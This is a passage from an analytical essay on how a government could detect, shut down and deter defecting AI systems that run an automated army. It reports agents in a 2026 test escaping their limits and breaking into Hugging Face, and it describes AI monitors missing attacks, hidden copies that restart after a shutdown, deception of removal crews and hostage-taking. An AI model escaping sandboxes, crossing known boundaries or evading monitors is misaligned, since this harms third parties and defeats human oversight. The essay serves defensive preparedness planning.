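The siege of Leningrad is a useful check because the German army was trying to starve the city. Its residents went through the winter of 1941–42 with very little food, heating or electricity. Historians commonly estimate that around 800,000 of about 2.5 million people, roughly a third, died during the siege, some of them from shelling. Some supplies reached the city across a frozen lake, and many residents left the same way.

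A third is far below 90 percent, but it is more than 300 times the share of the population that died in Puerto Rico. So a long blackout without outside help could kill a large part of a country's population, even though the 90 percent figure is a guess.

### What would happen to food

In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how a worldwide loss of electricity would affect yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. They built a statistical model of how yields depend on fertiliser, pesticides, machinery and other inputs, then reduced those inputs. In the model, yields fell by 15 to 37 percent in the first year, when farmers could still ration their stocks of these inputs, and by 35 to 48 percent once the stocks were gone. Some regions in Europe and the Americas lost up to 75 percent. Most African countries lost less, because their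 farmers already use fewer of these inputs.

In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (2025), Florian Ulrich Jehn and colleagues estimate that after such harvests most countries would lose between a quarter and half of their imports of the same four crops, which supply about 60 percent of the world's calories. The losses in the model come from smaller harvests, and ports without power and ships without fuel could increase them.

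Losing half the harvest would not necessarily starve half the population, because much of it now feeds animals and some becomes fuel. David Denkenberger, who contributed to both studies, and other colleagues have argued since 2016 that feeding everyone without industry would be technically feasible. People would have to waste less food, eat crops that now go to animals, and plant more land. Denkenberger helped found an organisation that promotes preparations for such disasters, so he has a professional interest in the problem being serious and solvable.

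His calculation covers the world's total food supply, but people in a city also need that food to reach them. If only Halvia lost power, farmers elsewhere would still bring in normal harvests and foreign governments could send grain. But the grain would have to get past armed drones at the coast and the borders, and into cities where ground robots control the checkpoints.

### How the toll grows with time

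Dividing the death rates for Spain, New York and Puerto Rico by the time without power gives 0.3 to 0.7 deaths per million residents per hour. In Halvia, that would be about 70 to 170 deaths a day. A three-day blackout would kill perhaps 200 to 500 people, and a month-long one would kill 2,000 to 5,000.

The near agreement between the three places may be a coincidence. The calculation treats a hurricane and a power failure on a mild spring day as the same sort of event. Kishore and colleagues also found no clear link between how remote a place was and its death rate, although the most remote homes went longest without power. They had only 38 deaths to compare, so they could easily have missed a link.

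The bigger problem is that the number of deaths per day would rise as the blackout continued. In Puerto Rico, ships and aircraft brought food, fuel and repair crews from the mainland. Without such help, hospitals would run out of diesel, then waterworks would run out of chemicals and shops out of food. Each shortage would cause more deaths, and people weakened by hunger would be more likely to die from dirty water. A blackout ten times as long could therefore kill far more than ten times as many people. No study has measured when deaths would start to rise sharply, which would depend heavily on the season and on how much food households had stored.

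### Keeping the power off until the threat is gone

A government would more readily accept a short blackout if it could be sure of ending it on time. But Gruetzemacher expects the danger to return to nearly its earlier level if people relax containment before neutralising the AI system. The system may also have learned from its failed attempt, and the population would have used up food, fuel and medicine that it would need for a second shutdown.

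If the loss of control is accidental, people might be able to neutralise the systems just by disabling the mechanism through which they set one another off. A hostile system could make itself much harder to remove. The hidden copy that Gruetzemacher imagines would include a small program that checks the news for signs that the emergency is ending, then restarts the AI with instructions written before the shutdown, so people could not assume that an inactive system was gone. A system still running in confinement could also try to deceive or persuade the people who came to remove it.

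Other AI tools might speed up the search. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread from computer to computer and use up the computing power a hostile AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. Both are speculative. Vermeer warns that people might lose control of these tools too, and doubts that the vermin could compete with a sophisticated AI. Gruetzemacher thinks both tools would be more useful for neutralisation than for stopping an attack in progress, but that a hunter would probably need as much freedom as the system it was hunting. To use a hunter, Halvia's government would have to release another AI system soon after losing control of one.

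Software also can't search a computer that is switched off, so Halvia would have to restore some electricity before knowing whether that was safe. It could restore power one area at a time, with networks disconnected, and start computers in what Gruetzemacher calls a safe mode, a restricted state that lets people check them before normal operation resumes.

Restoring power but keeping networks off would greatly reduce deaths, because water pumps, boilers and dialysis machines would work again while the search continued. But the electricity would also recharge Halvia's self-contained drones, unless crewed units already held the chargers.

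### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes according to how much disruption is justified in stopping them:

- **Class 0** allows measures that disrupt no more than a single data centre, such as closer monitoring or isolating one system.
- **Class 1** allows serious restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down groups of data centres, splitting up or shutting down networks, and recalling or disabling robots.
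- **Class 2** allows an emergency shutdown of power and production over wide areas, even though this would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

He expects a large jump between Class 0 and Class 1, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many, and shutting down two or three would rarely be enough. For Class 2, he wants very strong evidence of the threat and approval at the highest political level. He generally opposes letting automatic circuit breakers take such a step, because a false alarm could itself cause the catastrophe. He admits that people may be unable to get such evidence quickly, and suggests they might need a rule for acting when nobody can reach those in charge.

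Under his threshold rule, a government should use a class of measures when the harm from the incident is about as great as the harm the measures would do. A shutdown that might kill 5,000 people would not be a reasonable response to a faulty robot that had killed three. The rule also gives officials a reason to estimate the harm from each measure before an emergency.

However, the rule has two gaps as a guide to decisions. Gruetzemacher describes the threshold as a level of damage that society has already suffered, but a hostile system might do little damage until it was ready to win. A government that waited for thousands of deaths could wait too long, so it would have to compare the harm of the shutdown with the harm it expected from the system. The rule also leaves out the chance that a shutdown fails. Accepting 5,000 deaths to prevent 10,000 makes sense if the shutdown is certain to work,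 but is much harder to justify if it has a one-in-ten chance of working.

### A formula for deciding

Neither Gruetzemacher nor Vermeer gives a formula for this decision. The formula below is a simplified illustration with invented inputs. Let $q$ be the chance that the threat is real, meaning that the machines will win if the government does nothing. Let $s$ be the chance that the destruction stops a real threat, $L$ the loss if the machines win, and $C$ the harm the destruction causes.

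If the government does nothing, its expected loss is $qL$. If it destroys the infrastructure, there are three possible outcomes:

- The threat was never real, which has a chance of $1-q$. The government has paid $C$ for nothing.
- The threat was real and the destruction stops it, which has a chance of $qs$. The loss is again $C$.
- The threat was real and the destruction fails, which has a chance of $q(1-s)$. Assume that the loss is then $L$ in total, because the machines would have destroyed everything that the government destroyed.

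The expected loss from acting is the sum of these:

$$(1-q)C + qsC + q(1-s)L.$$

This is lower than $qL$ only if

$$\frac{C}{L} < \frac{qs}{1 - q(1-s)}.$$

Suppose the destruction has a 30 percent chance of working ($s = 0.3$). If the government thinks there is an even chance that the threat is real, it should accept harm from the destruction of no more than about 23 percent of the loss it fears. If it is 90 percent sure the threat is real, the limit rises to about 73 percent.

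Much of that increase comes from the assumption about failure. The assumption is reasonable if $L$ means that everyone dies, because the damage then can't kill anyone who would otherwise have lived. But if the machines would have kept people alive and ruled them, a failed attempt leaves them with both the damage and the defeat, so the loss is $L + C$ and the limit becomes $qs$. The table shows how much difference this makes.

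| Chance the threat is real ($q$) | Chance the destruction works ($s$) | Highest acceptable $C/L$ if failure costs $L$ | Highest acceptable $C/L$ if failure costs $L + C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

Suppose Halvia's government believes that the machines would kill a million people if they won. A month-long blackout that killed 5,000 people would do 0.5 percent as much harm, which is below every limit in the table. A blackout that killed 300,000 would do 30 percent as much. With $s = 0.3$, the government should reject that blackout at even odds. At 90 percent certainty, the answer depends on how much harm a failed attempt would do, since 30 percent is below one limit and above the other. If the blackout killed 90 percent of the population, it would be far worse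 than the defeat it was meant to prevent. The government's choice could therefore depend more on how long the power stayed off than on how sure it was about the machines.

The formula compares destruction only with doing nothing, but the government may also be able to disconnect one data centre or send in a crewed unit. If a milder measure has a similar chance of working, the government should use it instead, even when destruction passes the test. It might also do better to wait a day and learn more, although waiting could let the machines copy themselves or capture more fuel.

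The inputs also depend on one another. A longer blackout might raise $s$ by draining the drones' supplies, but it also raises $C$, and after some weeks it could lower $s$ because the crewed units would be short of food and diesel too. Food stores and hospital generators would lower $C$, so preparation can change whether a measure is within the limit.

No one knows what number to use for $q$. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, report that there is no scientific consensus on the probability that AI threatens human existence. They argue that governments should regulate AI anyway, under the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to postpone protection against irreversible harm. The principle gives much less guidance when the protection would itself kill many people. Officials in Halvia would also have to estimate a different probability,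 that these particular machines were about to win, and they might have to rely on sensors the machines controlled.

The choice of $L$ can decide the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. If an official counts human extinction as the loss of all future generations, $L$ becomes so large that $C/L$ is close to zero for almost any disaster. The formula would then justify blacking out a continent on a one-in-a-thousand suspicion. An official who counts only people now alive would reach a very different conclusion from the same facts.

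Finally, the formula adds up deaths but leaves out who dies. The blackouts in Spain and Puerto Rico killed mainly older, poorer or sicker people, and the same groups would bear most of the risk in Halvia. If the shutdown also cut off a neighbouring country, people there would die because of a decision they had no say in.

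## Giving the order in time, and whether the threat would deter

Comparing the harm from a shutdown with the harm it might prevent is useful only while the government still has time to choose. Before Halvia's officials could cut off anything, someone would have to notice that the machines had defected, work out who or what was behind it, find a person with the authority to give the order, and reach people who would carry it out. By the earlier estimate, an AI system with a fast fibre line could copy itself in about 13 minutes, so if each of these four steps took even ten minutes, the shutdown would come too late to prevent that.

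The threat of being shut down might be enough to keep the machines obedient without the government having to act. But the threat would deter them less if they expected a slow or confused response, so deterrence also depends on how quickly people could act.

### Missed warnings at OpenAI

The best real evidence on noticing comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack. It intended them to work separately and without internet access. They got round both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026)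 reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board between 7 and 13 July.

The dates below come from OpenAI's summary and from the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
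| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI took it offline and closed some of the gaps |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its own agents with the attack |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in to work out that its agents were responsible, including four days after the victim had gone public. It made the connection almost by accident. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were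 investigating the same incident.

OpenAI had plenty of alarms, but on 27 June its staff knew roughly what the agents were doing and still misjudged how much it mattered. The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board. Halvia's officers could easily make the same mistake, because in a force of 110,000 machines some will lose contact or misread an order every day.

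The agents' motive would also have misled anyone who tried to identify the attacker by asking who stood to gain. Most of the agents already had the answers but kept attacking because they had read that the test would also check how they found them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the agents because they ran on computers it controlled. Its staff could end the tests and lock away the main model's files. In Halvia, armed robots would stand between the staff and the computers. The incident is therefore better evidence about how long people take to recognise a problem than about how hard it is to fix. Even on recognition, the comparison is imperfect, because people would notice robots shooting at a checkpoint in far less than nine days, although they could need that long to find out why.

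### What officials did in RAND's exercise

RAND had already used an exercise called Robot Insurgency to present this kind of uncertainty to people who might one day have to deal with it. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

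The four groups had 50 places between them. Current or former senior officials filled seven, other government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the remaining 33. One group consisted of three senior officials and eight other government staff, while another had one government staff member and eleven analysts.

In the first half, a cyberattack hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power equipment across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

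The response participants wanted depended on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and favoured a forceful response that would also discourage Chinese moves against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had done it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against a country and ask for its help in the same week, so a wrong guess on the first day could rule out the right response later.

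Because of this, participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Isolating the military data centres would make sense in Halvia too, whether a fault, a scheming AI or rebel officers caused the defection.

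All four groups doubted that the United States could shut down such machines on a wide scale. They wanted to know which infrastructure to unplug first, and since nobody had a list, they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted:

- a way to shut down chosen machines with help from the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad
- experts who could quickly analyse an AI system and trace its origin or owner
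- backups for services such as finance, food and health care
- a private channel to Beijing for discussing a rogue AI
- ways to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis
- a means of counterattack, with suggestions ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons

Some participants thought the off switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, because an attacker could disable a software switch. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials needed to organise the response. Two groups debated whether the government should ask citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves, and neither reached agreement. Some participants favoured the idea, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the response depended on.

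An exercise like this is good at exposing gaps. For example, officials who have to choose what to unplug discover within minutes that they have no list. The exercise can't show how likely the crisis is or whether any of the measures would work, because the organisers wrote the AI's moves in advance. They also adjusted the scenario between runs, so the agreement among the four groups is weaker evidence than if all four had faced the same scenario. And they told participants after a week that AI agents were definitely responsible, whereas OpenAI took longer than that to trace an attack by its own agents, even with full access to the computers involved.

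### Who may order a shutdown

Halvia's government owns its military data centres and can order its own staff to switch them off. The legal questions are harder when the same software runs in a commercial building, or when the government wants to cut off civilian electricity.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, the RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) examines the local version of this problem. Firefighters may clearly have the authority to cut the electricity to a burning building, but Jackson warns that it is far more complicated to cut off a data centre because someone suspects that an AI agent inside is disrupting the city. Officials could end up negotiating with several owners and customers while the damage spreads. Even officials with clear authority might not know what to switch off, because many customers share a data centre and the operator may struggle to tell whose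 software is causing the trouble. Jackson thinks this could be impossible in the time available unless local officials and companies have prepared for it.

National governments have wider powers, but lawmakers wrote them for other emergencies, and none of the three laws below mentions AI. The US Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. It is decades older than the internet, and lawyers disagree about how far it reaches. A 2015 law lets the energy secretary give orders to electricity companies once the president has declared a grid security emergency, but the orders have to protect or restore the grid's reliability, so the law is an awkward basis for a deliberate blackout. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations on almost any subject, and Parliament has to approve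 them within seven days.

AI laws have focused on preventing and reporting incidents. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but it gives the state no power to switch a model off. A 2024 California bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it.

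Companies can stop a model on their own servers without any special law. But they can't shut down a powerful AI system by switching off one machine, because it runs on many computers at once, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026). OpenAI adopted a new rule after the Hugging Face attack. If an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning raises an alarm, the staff on duty must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before the rule, the default was to continue, so on 27 June the staff needed a reason to stop the test.

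Thirty minutes is short compared with the days the agents spent inside Hugging Face, but during the attack one agent told another to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but this is easier to claim about an attack the company has already studied.

Monitors can also miss attacks. Anthropic, another AI developer, ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, the monitor missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Anthropic designed those attacks for the test, so the results don't show what share of real attacks the monitor would miss. But they suggest that a company shouldn't rely on an alarm to begin its response. None of these company procedures would affect a drone that carries its own computer.

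### Reaching people who will act

Suppose Halvia's government decides on a regional blackout and has to get the order to crews at 20 sites. If each crew has a 90 percent chance of receiving the order, believing it and carrying it out, the chance that all 20 do so is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\ \text{percent}.$$

On average, 18 sites would shut down and two would keep running. That might be enough to protect a city from a runaway process, but Halvia's military data centres need less than 2 percent of the country's electricity, which the two remaining sites could supply.

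The machines could also threaten the crews. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how developers could justify the claim that an AI system is safe, reports a survey of 30 people. Seventeen percent said they would not report an AI system's misbehaviour if it threatened to make them suffer later, and two people said they would break into an office to help steal a storage drive for a powerful AI. Respondents may not know how they would really behave, but an armed drone outside an engineer's house would be a more convincing threat than the one in the survey.

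Crews could have standing instructions to shut down if they lose contact with the capital. The machines then could not prevent a shutdown by cutting the telephone lines. However, a storm that cut the same lines might cause the crews to black out the country.

### What the machines would have to value

If acting in time is so difficult, preventing the defection by threat looks attractive. Clymer and colleagues give a condition under which the risk of failure would keep an AI system from misbehaving. Let $D$ be the value to the machines of continuing to obey, $W$ the value of defecting and winning, $F$ the value of defecting and failing, and $p$ the chance of failing. The machines should keep obeying if

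$$D > (1-p)W + pF.$$

If winning is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, this simplifies to $p > 1 - D$. A chance of failure above 10 percent would deter machines that are nearly as well off obeying as winning, with $D = 0.9$, but it would take a chance above 80 percent to deter machines with $D = 0.2$. Clymer and colleagues worry about an AI system that wants to transform the world or control a large part of the universe. Nothing people could offer such a system would be worth nearly as much to it, so it might take almost any risk.

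In Halvia, failure means that people carry out the shutdown and it works, so $p = cs$, where $c$ is the chance that they carry it out and $s$ is the chance that it then works. With the earlier figure of $s = 0.3$ and an even chance that the government carries out the shutdown, $p$ is 0.15, and the threat deters only machines with $D$ above 0.85. Even if the government were certain to act, the threat would deter only machines with $D$ above 0.7.

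The government's threat is also hard to believe because Halvia would be threatening to black out its own cities, whereas a nuclear power threatens an enemy's. The machines could estimate the harm as well as any ministry. They might calculate that a month without electricity could kill thousands of residents, and conclude that no minister would give the order. A threat to use HEMP would be even less believable because other nuclear powers could mistake the launch for an attack on them.

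All of this assumes that the machines weigh outcomes against one another. Clymer and colleagues think that is a reasonable model of the most dangerous AI systems, because a system that pursues a bad outcome intelligently behaves as if it prefers that outcome. Machines that defected because of a faulty update might not fit the model. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent's written reasoning described the break-in as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, but the agent carried on because its goal was to find a solution. The case shows that an AI system can recognise a boundary and still cross it, but it is little evidence of how the agent would have responded to a threat, because nobody had threatened it.

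### Striking first and taking hostages

A threat can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Suppose obeying is worth 0.9 to Halvia's machines and attacking today would give them a 30 percent chance of winning. If they expect to keep running as long as they obey, obeying is clearly better. But if they think there is a chance $h$ that people will shut them down anyway, obeying is worth only $0.9(1-h)$, and attacking becomes the better choice once $h$ exceeds two-thirds.

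The government would therefore have to convince the machines that it could shut them down but wouldn't while they obeyed. A defence ministry that replaces its software every few years would have difficulty making the second promise. Clymer and colleagues discuss making obedience more rewarding, for example by giving an AI system control of a large server after some years of good work. They acknowledge that money or computing power could also help the system do harm.

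The timing of preparations matters for the same reason. If a government spent five years building off switches while machines already ran its army, the machines would have a reason to defect before the switches were finished. A country would do better to build the switches before it hands over its army.

The machines could answer the government's threat with one of their own by taking hostages. If they controlled the grid, they could threaten to cut power to hospitals if a crewed unit approached the data centres. They would have an advantage in this bargaining because people have written in great detail about what they care about, while nobody knows what a defecting machine cares about.

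Jackson recommends tools that would let a data-centre operator cut off one customer's AI and leave other customers' systems running. He proposes them for accidents, but in Halvia they would also protect hospitals whose records share a data centre with the robots' software. Backup generators and paper records would help too, because a threat to cut off a hospital's power is weaker if the hospital can manage for a few weeks without it.

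### Whether resilience would make the threat credible

Gruetzemacher argues that preparation can make the threat believable. Leaders hesitate to shut down power and networks because so many people would die. If the population had food, medicine and some backup power, fewer would die, and leaders would be more likely to give the order. An AI system planning a takeover would have to allow for that, so the preparations could deter it even if nobody ever used them.

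In the formula, preparation raises $c$, the chance that Halvia's government would act. If $c$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while $s$ stays at 0.3, the threat deters machines with $D$ above 0.76 instead of 0.94. The gain is modest because a shutdown that usually fails deters little even when it is certain to be ordered. But a population that can hold out longer also gives a shutdown more time to drain the machines' fuel. If $s$ also rises to 0.7, the threshold falls to 0.44.

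Gruetzemacher considers such preparations more politically feasible than slowing AI development. Sceptics doubt that anyone can harden a whole society in time. Defenders would have to protect water, food, hospitals, vehicles, weapons and the people who run them, while an attacker would need only one way in. Human attackers have already beaten some standard protections. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, reached computers with no internet connection at an Iranian uranium plant. The work would take years and would need repeating whenever systems changed, and voters would first have to believe in a danger that most have never thought about.

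The history of other threats supports the sceptics. After 11 September 2001, researchers worried that companies would hesitate to protect themselves if damage could still reach them through less careful neighbours. Jackson expects the same problem with AI. He also notes that civil defence was at most a small part of American strategy in the Cold War, even though the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads. Gruetzemacher himself admits that hardening would need significant resources and that it is unclear which organisation could manage it.

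These objections are most convincing against the hope of closing every route to an AI takeover. Helping people survive a few weeks without electricity is a smaller task, and even partial success is useful. A household with stored food is better off whether a government, a hostile AI or a storm cuts the power. Jackson points out that measures like this work before anyone identifies the cause of an incident, the question that divided RAND's participants.

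### What four preparations would cost

Gruetzemacher gives no costs for his proposals. The table estimates the costs for Halvia, which has 10 million residents and 110,000 machines. The wages, prices and staff numbers are assumptions, and the real costs could be several times higher or lower.

| Preparation | Assumptions | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manual shutdown of the grid | Two people always on duty at 50 power plants and main substations, with five staff to cover each post, at $60,000 a year | $30 million a year |
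| Hardware that stops a robot without regular human permission | $500 for each of 110,000 machines | $55 million once |
| Stored food | 0.6 kilograms of grain per person per day for 90 days, or 540,000 tonnes at $400 a tonne | $216 million once, plus storage and replacement |
| Crewed reserves | 5,000 full-time soldiers at $100,000 a year for pay, training and supplies | $500 million a year, plus vehicles |

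Manual shutdown is cheap because most power stations already have switches and breakers that people can operate. Gruetzemacher wants switches that a cyberattack cannot override, and wants two people to prove their identity in person before anyone restarts a plant. The bigger drawback is that a saboteur or a foreign commando unit could use the same switches. Even in an ordinary winter, a mistaken shutdown could kill people. Shutting down power stations also wouldn't affect the diesel in the army's depots.

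The permission hardware is the only one of the four that could stop self-contained drones without anyone reaching them or their supplies. Its main drawback is that some drones would stop when they shouldn't. If every machine needs a new permission each day and one renewal in a thousand fails, 110 loyal machines will shut down every day. Enemy jamming could make that far worse. Week-long permissions would cause fewer failures, but a drone could then fight for up to a week after defecting. The people who issue the permissions would also need strong protection, since machines that captured them could force them to keep renewing.

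A similar lock could work on data centres. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need strengthening against skilled attempts to bypass them, according to Axios. Countries would also have to agree to put the lock in all the most advanced chips, or an AI system could move to chips without one.

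Stockpiling food is the least controversial preparation. Switzerland and Finland already keep national reserves of staples, though not because of AI. Gruetzemacher says food is probably the easiest place to start, and that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. The grain is affordable, at about $22 a person, but Halvia would have to store it in people's neighbourhoods because robots at the checkpoints could stop deliveries from a central warehouse. People would also need clean water and a way to cook.

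The crewed reserve costs the most and is the hardest to justify in a budget, since Halvia automated its army partly to stop paying soldiers. To pass the four tests for a surviving weapon, it would also need its own fuel, parts and workshops, so Halvia would pay for much of the old army twice. Part-time reservists would cost less but would have less practice, and the government might not be able to contact them. A human force can also attempt a coup. But people have to enter the data centres and hold the fuel depots, and none of the other three preparations provides them.

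Halvia could cheaply check whether its preparations worked at all by holding a yearly drill. Crews would shut down a power plant by hand while a reserve unit tried to reach a data centre without phones or networks. The government would learn how long each step took and which crews never received the message. It would learn much less about what the machines would do to stop the crews and the reserve unit, because the machines would still be obeying orders during the drill.
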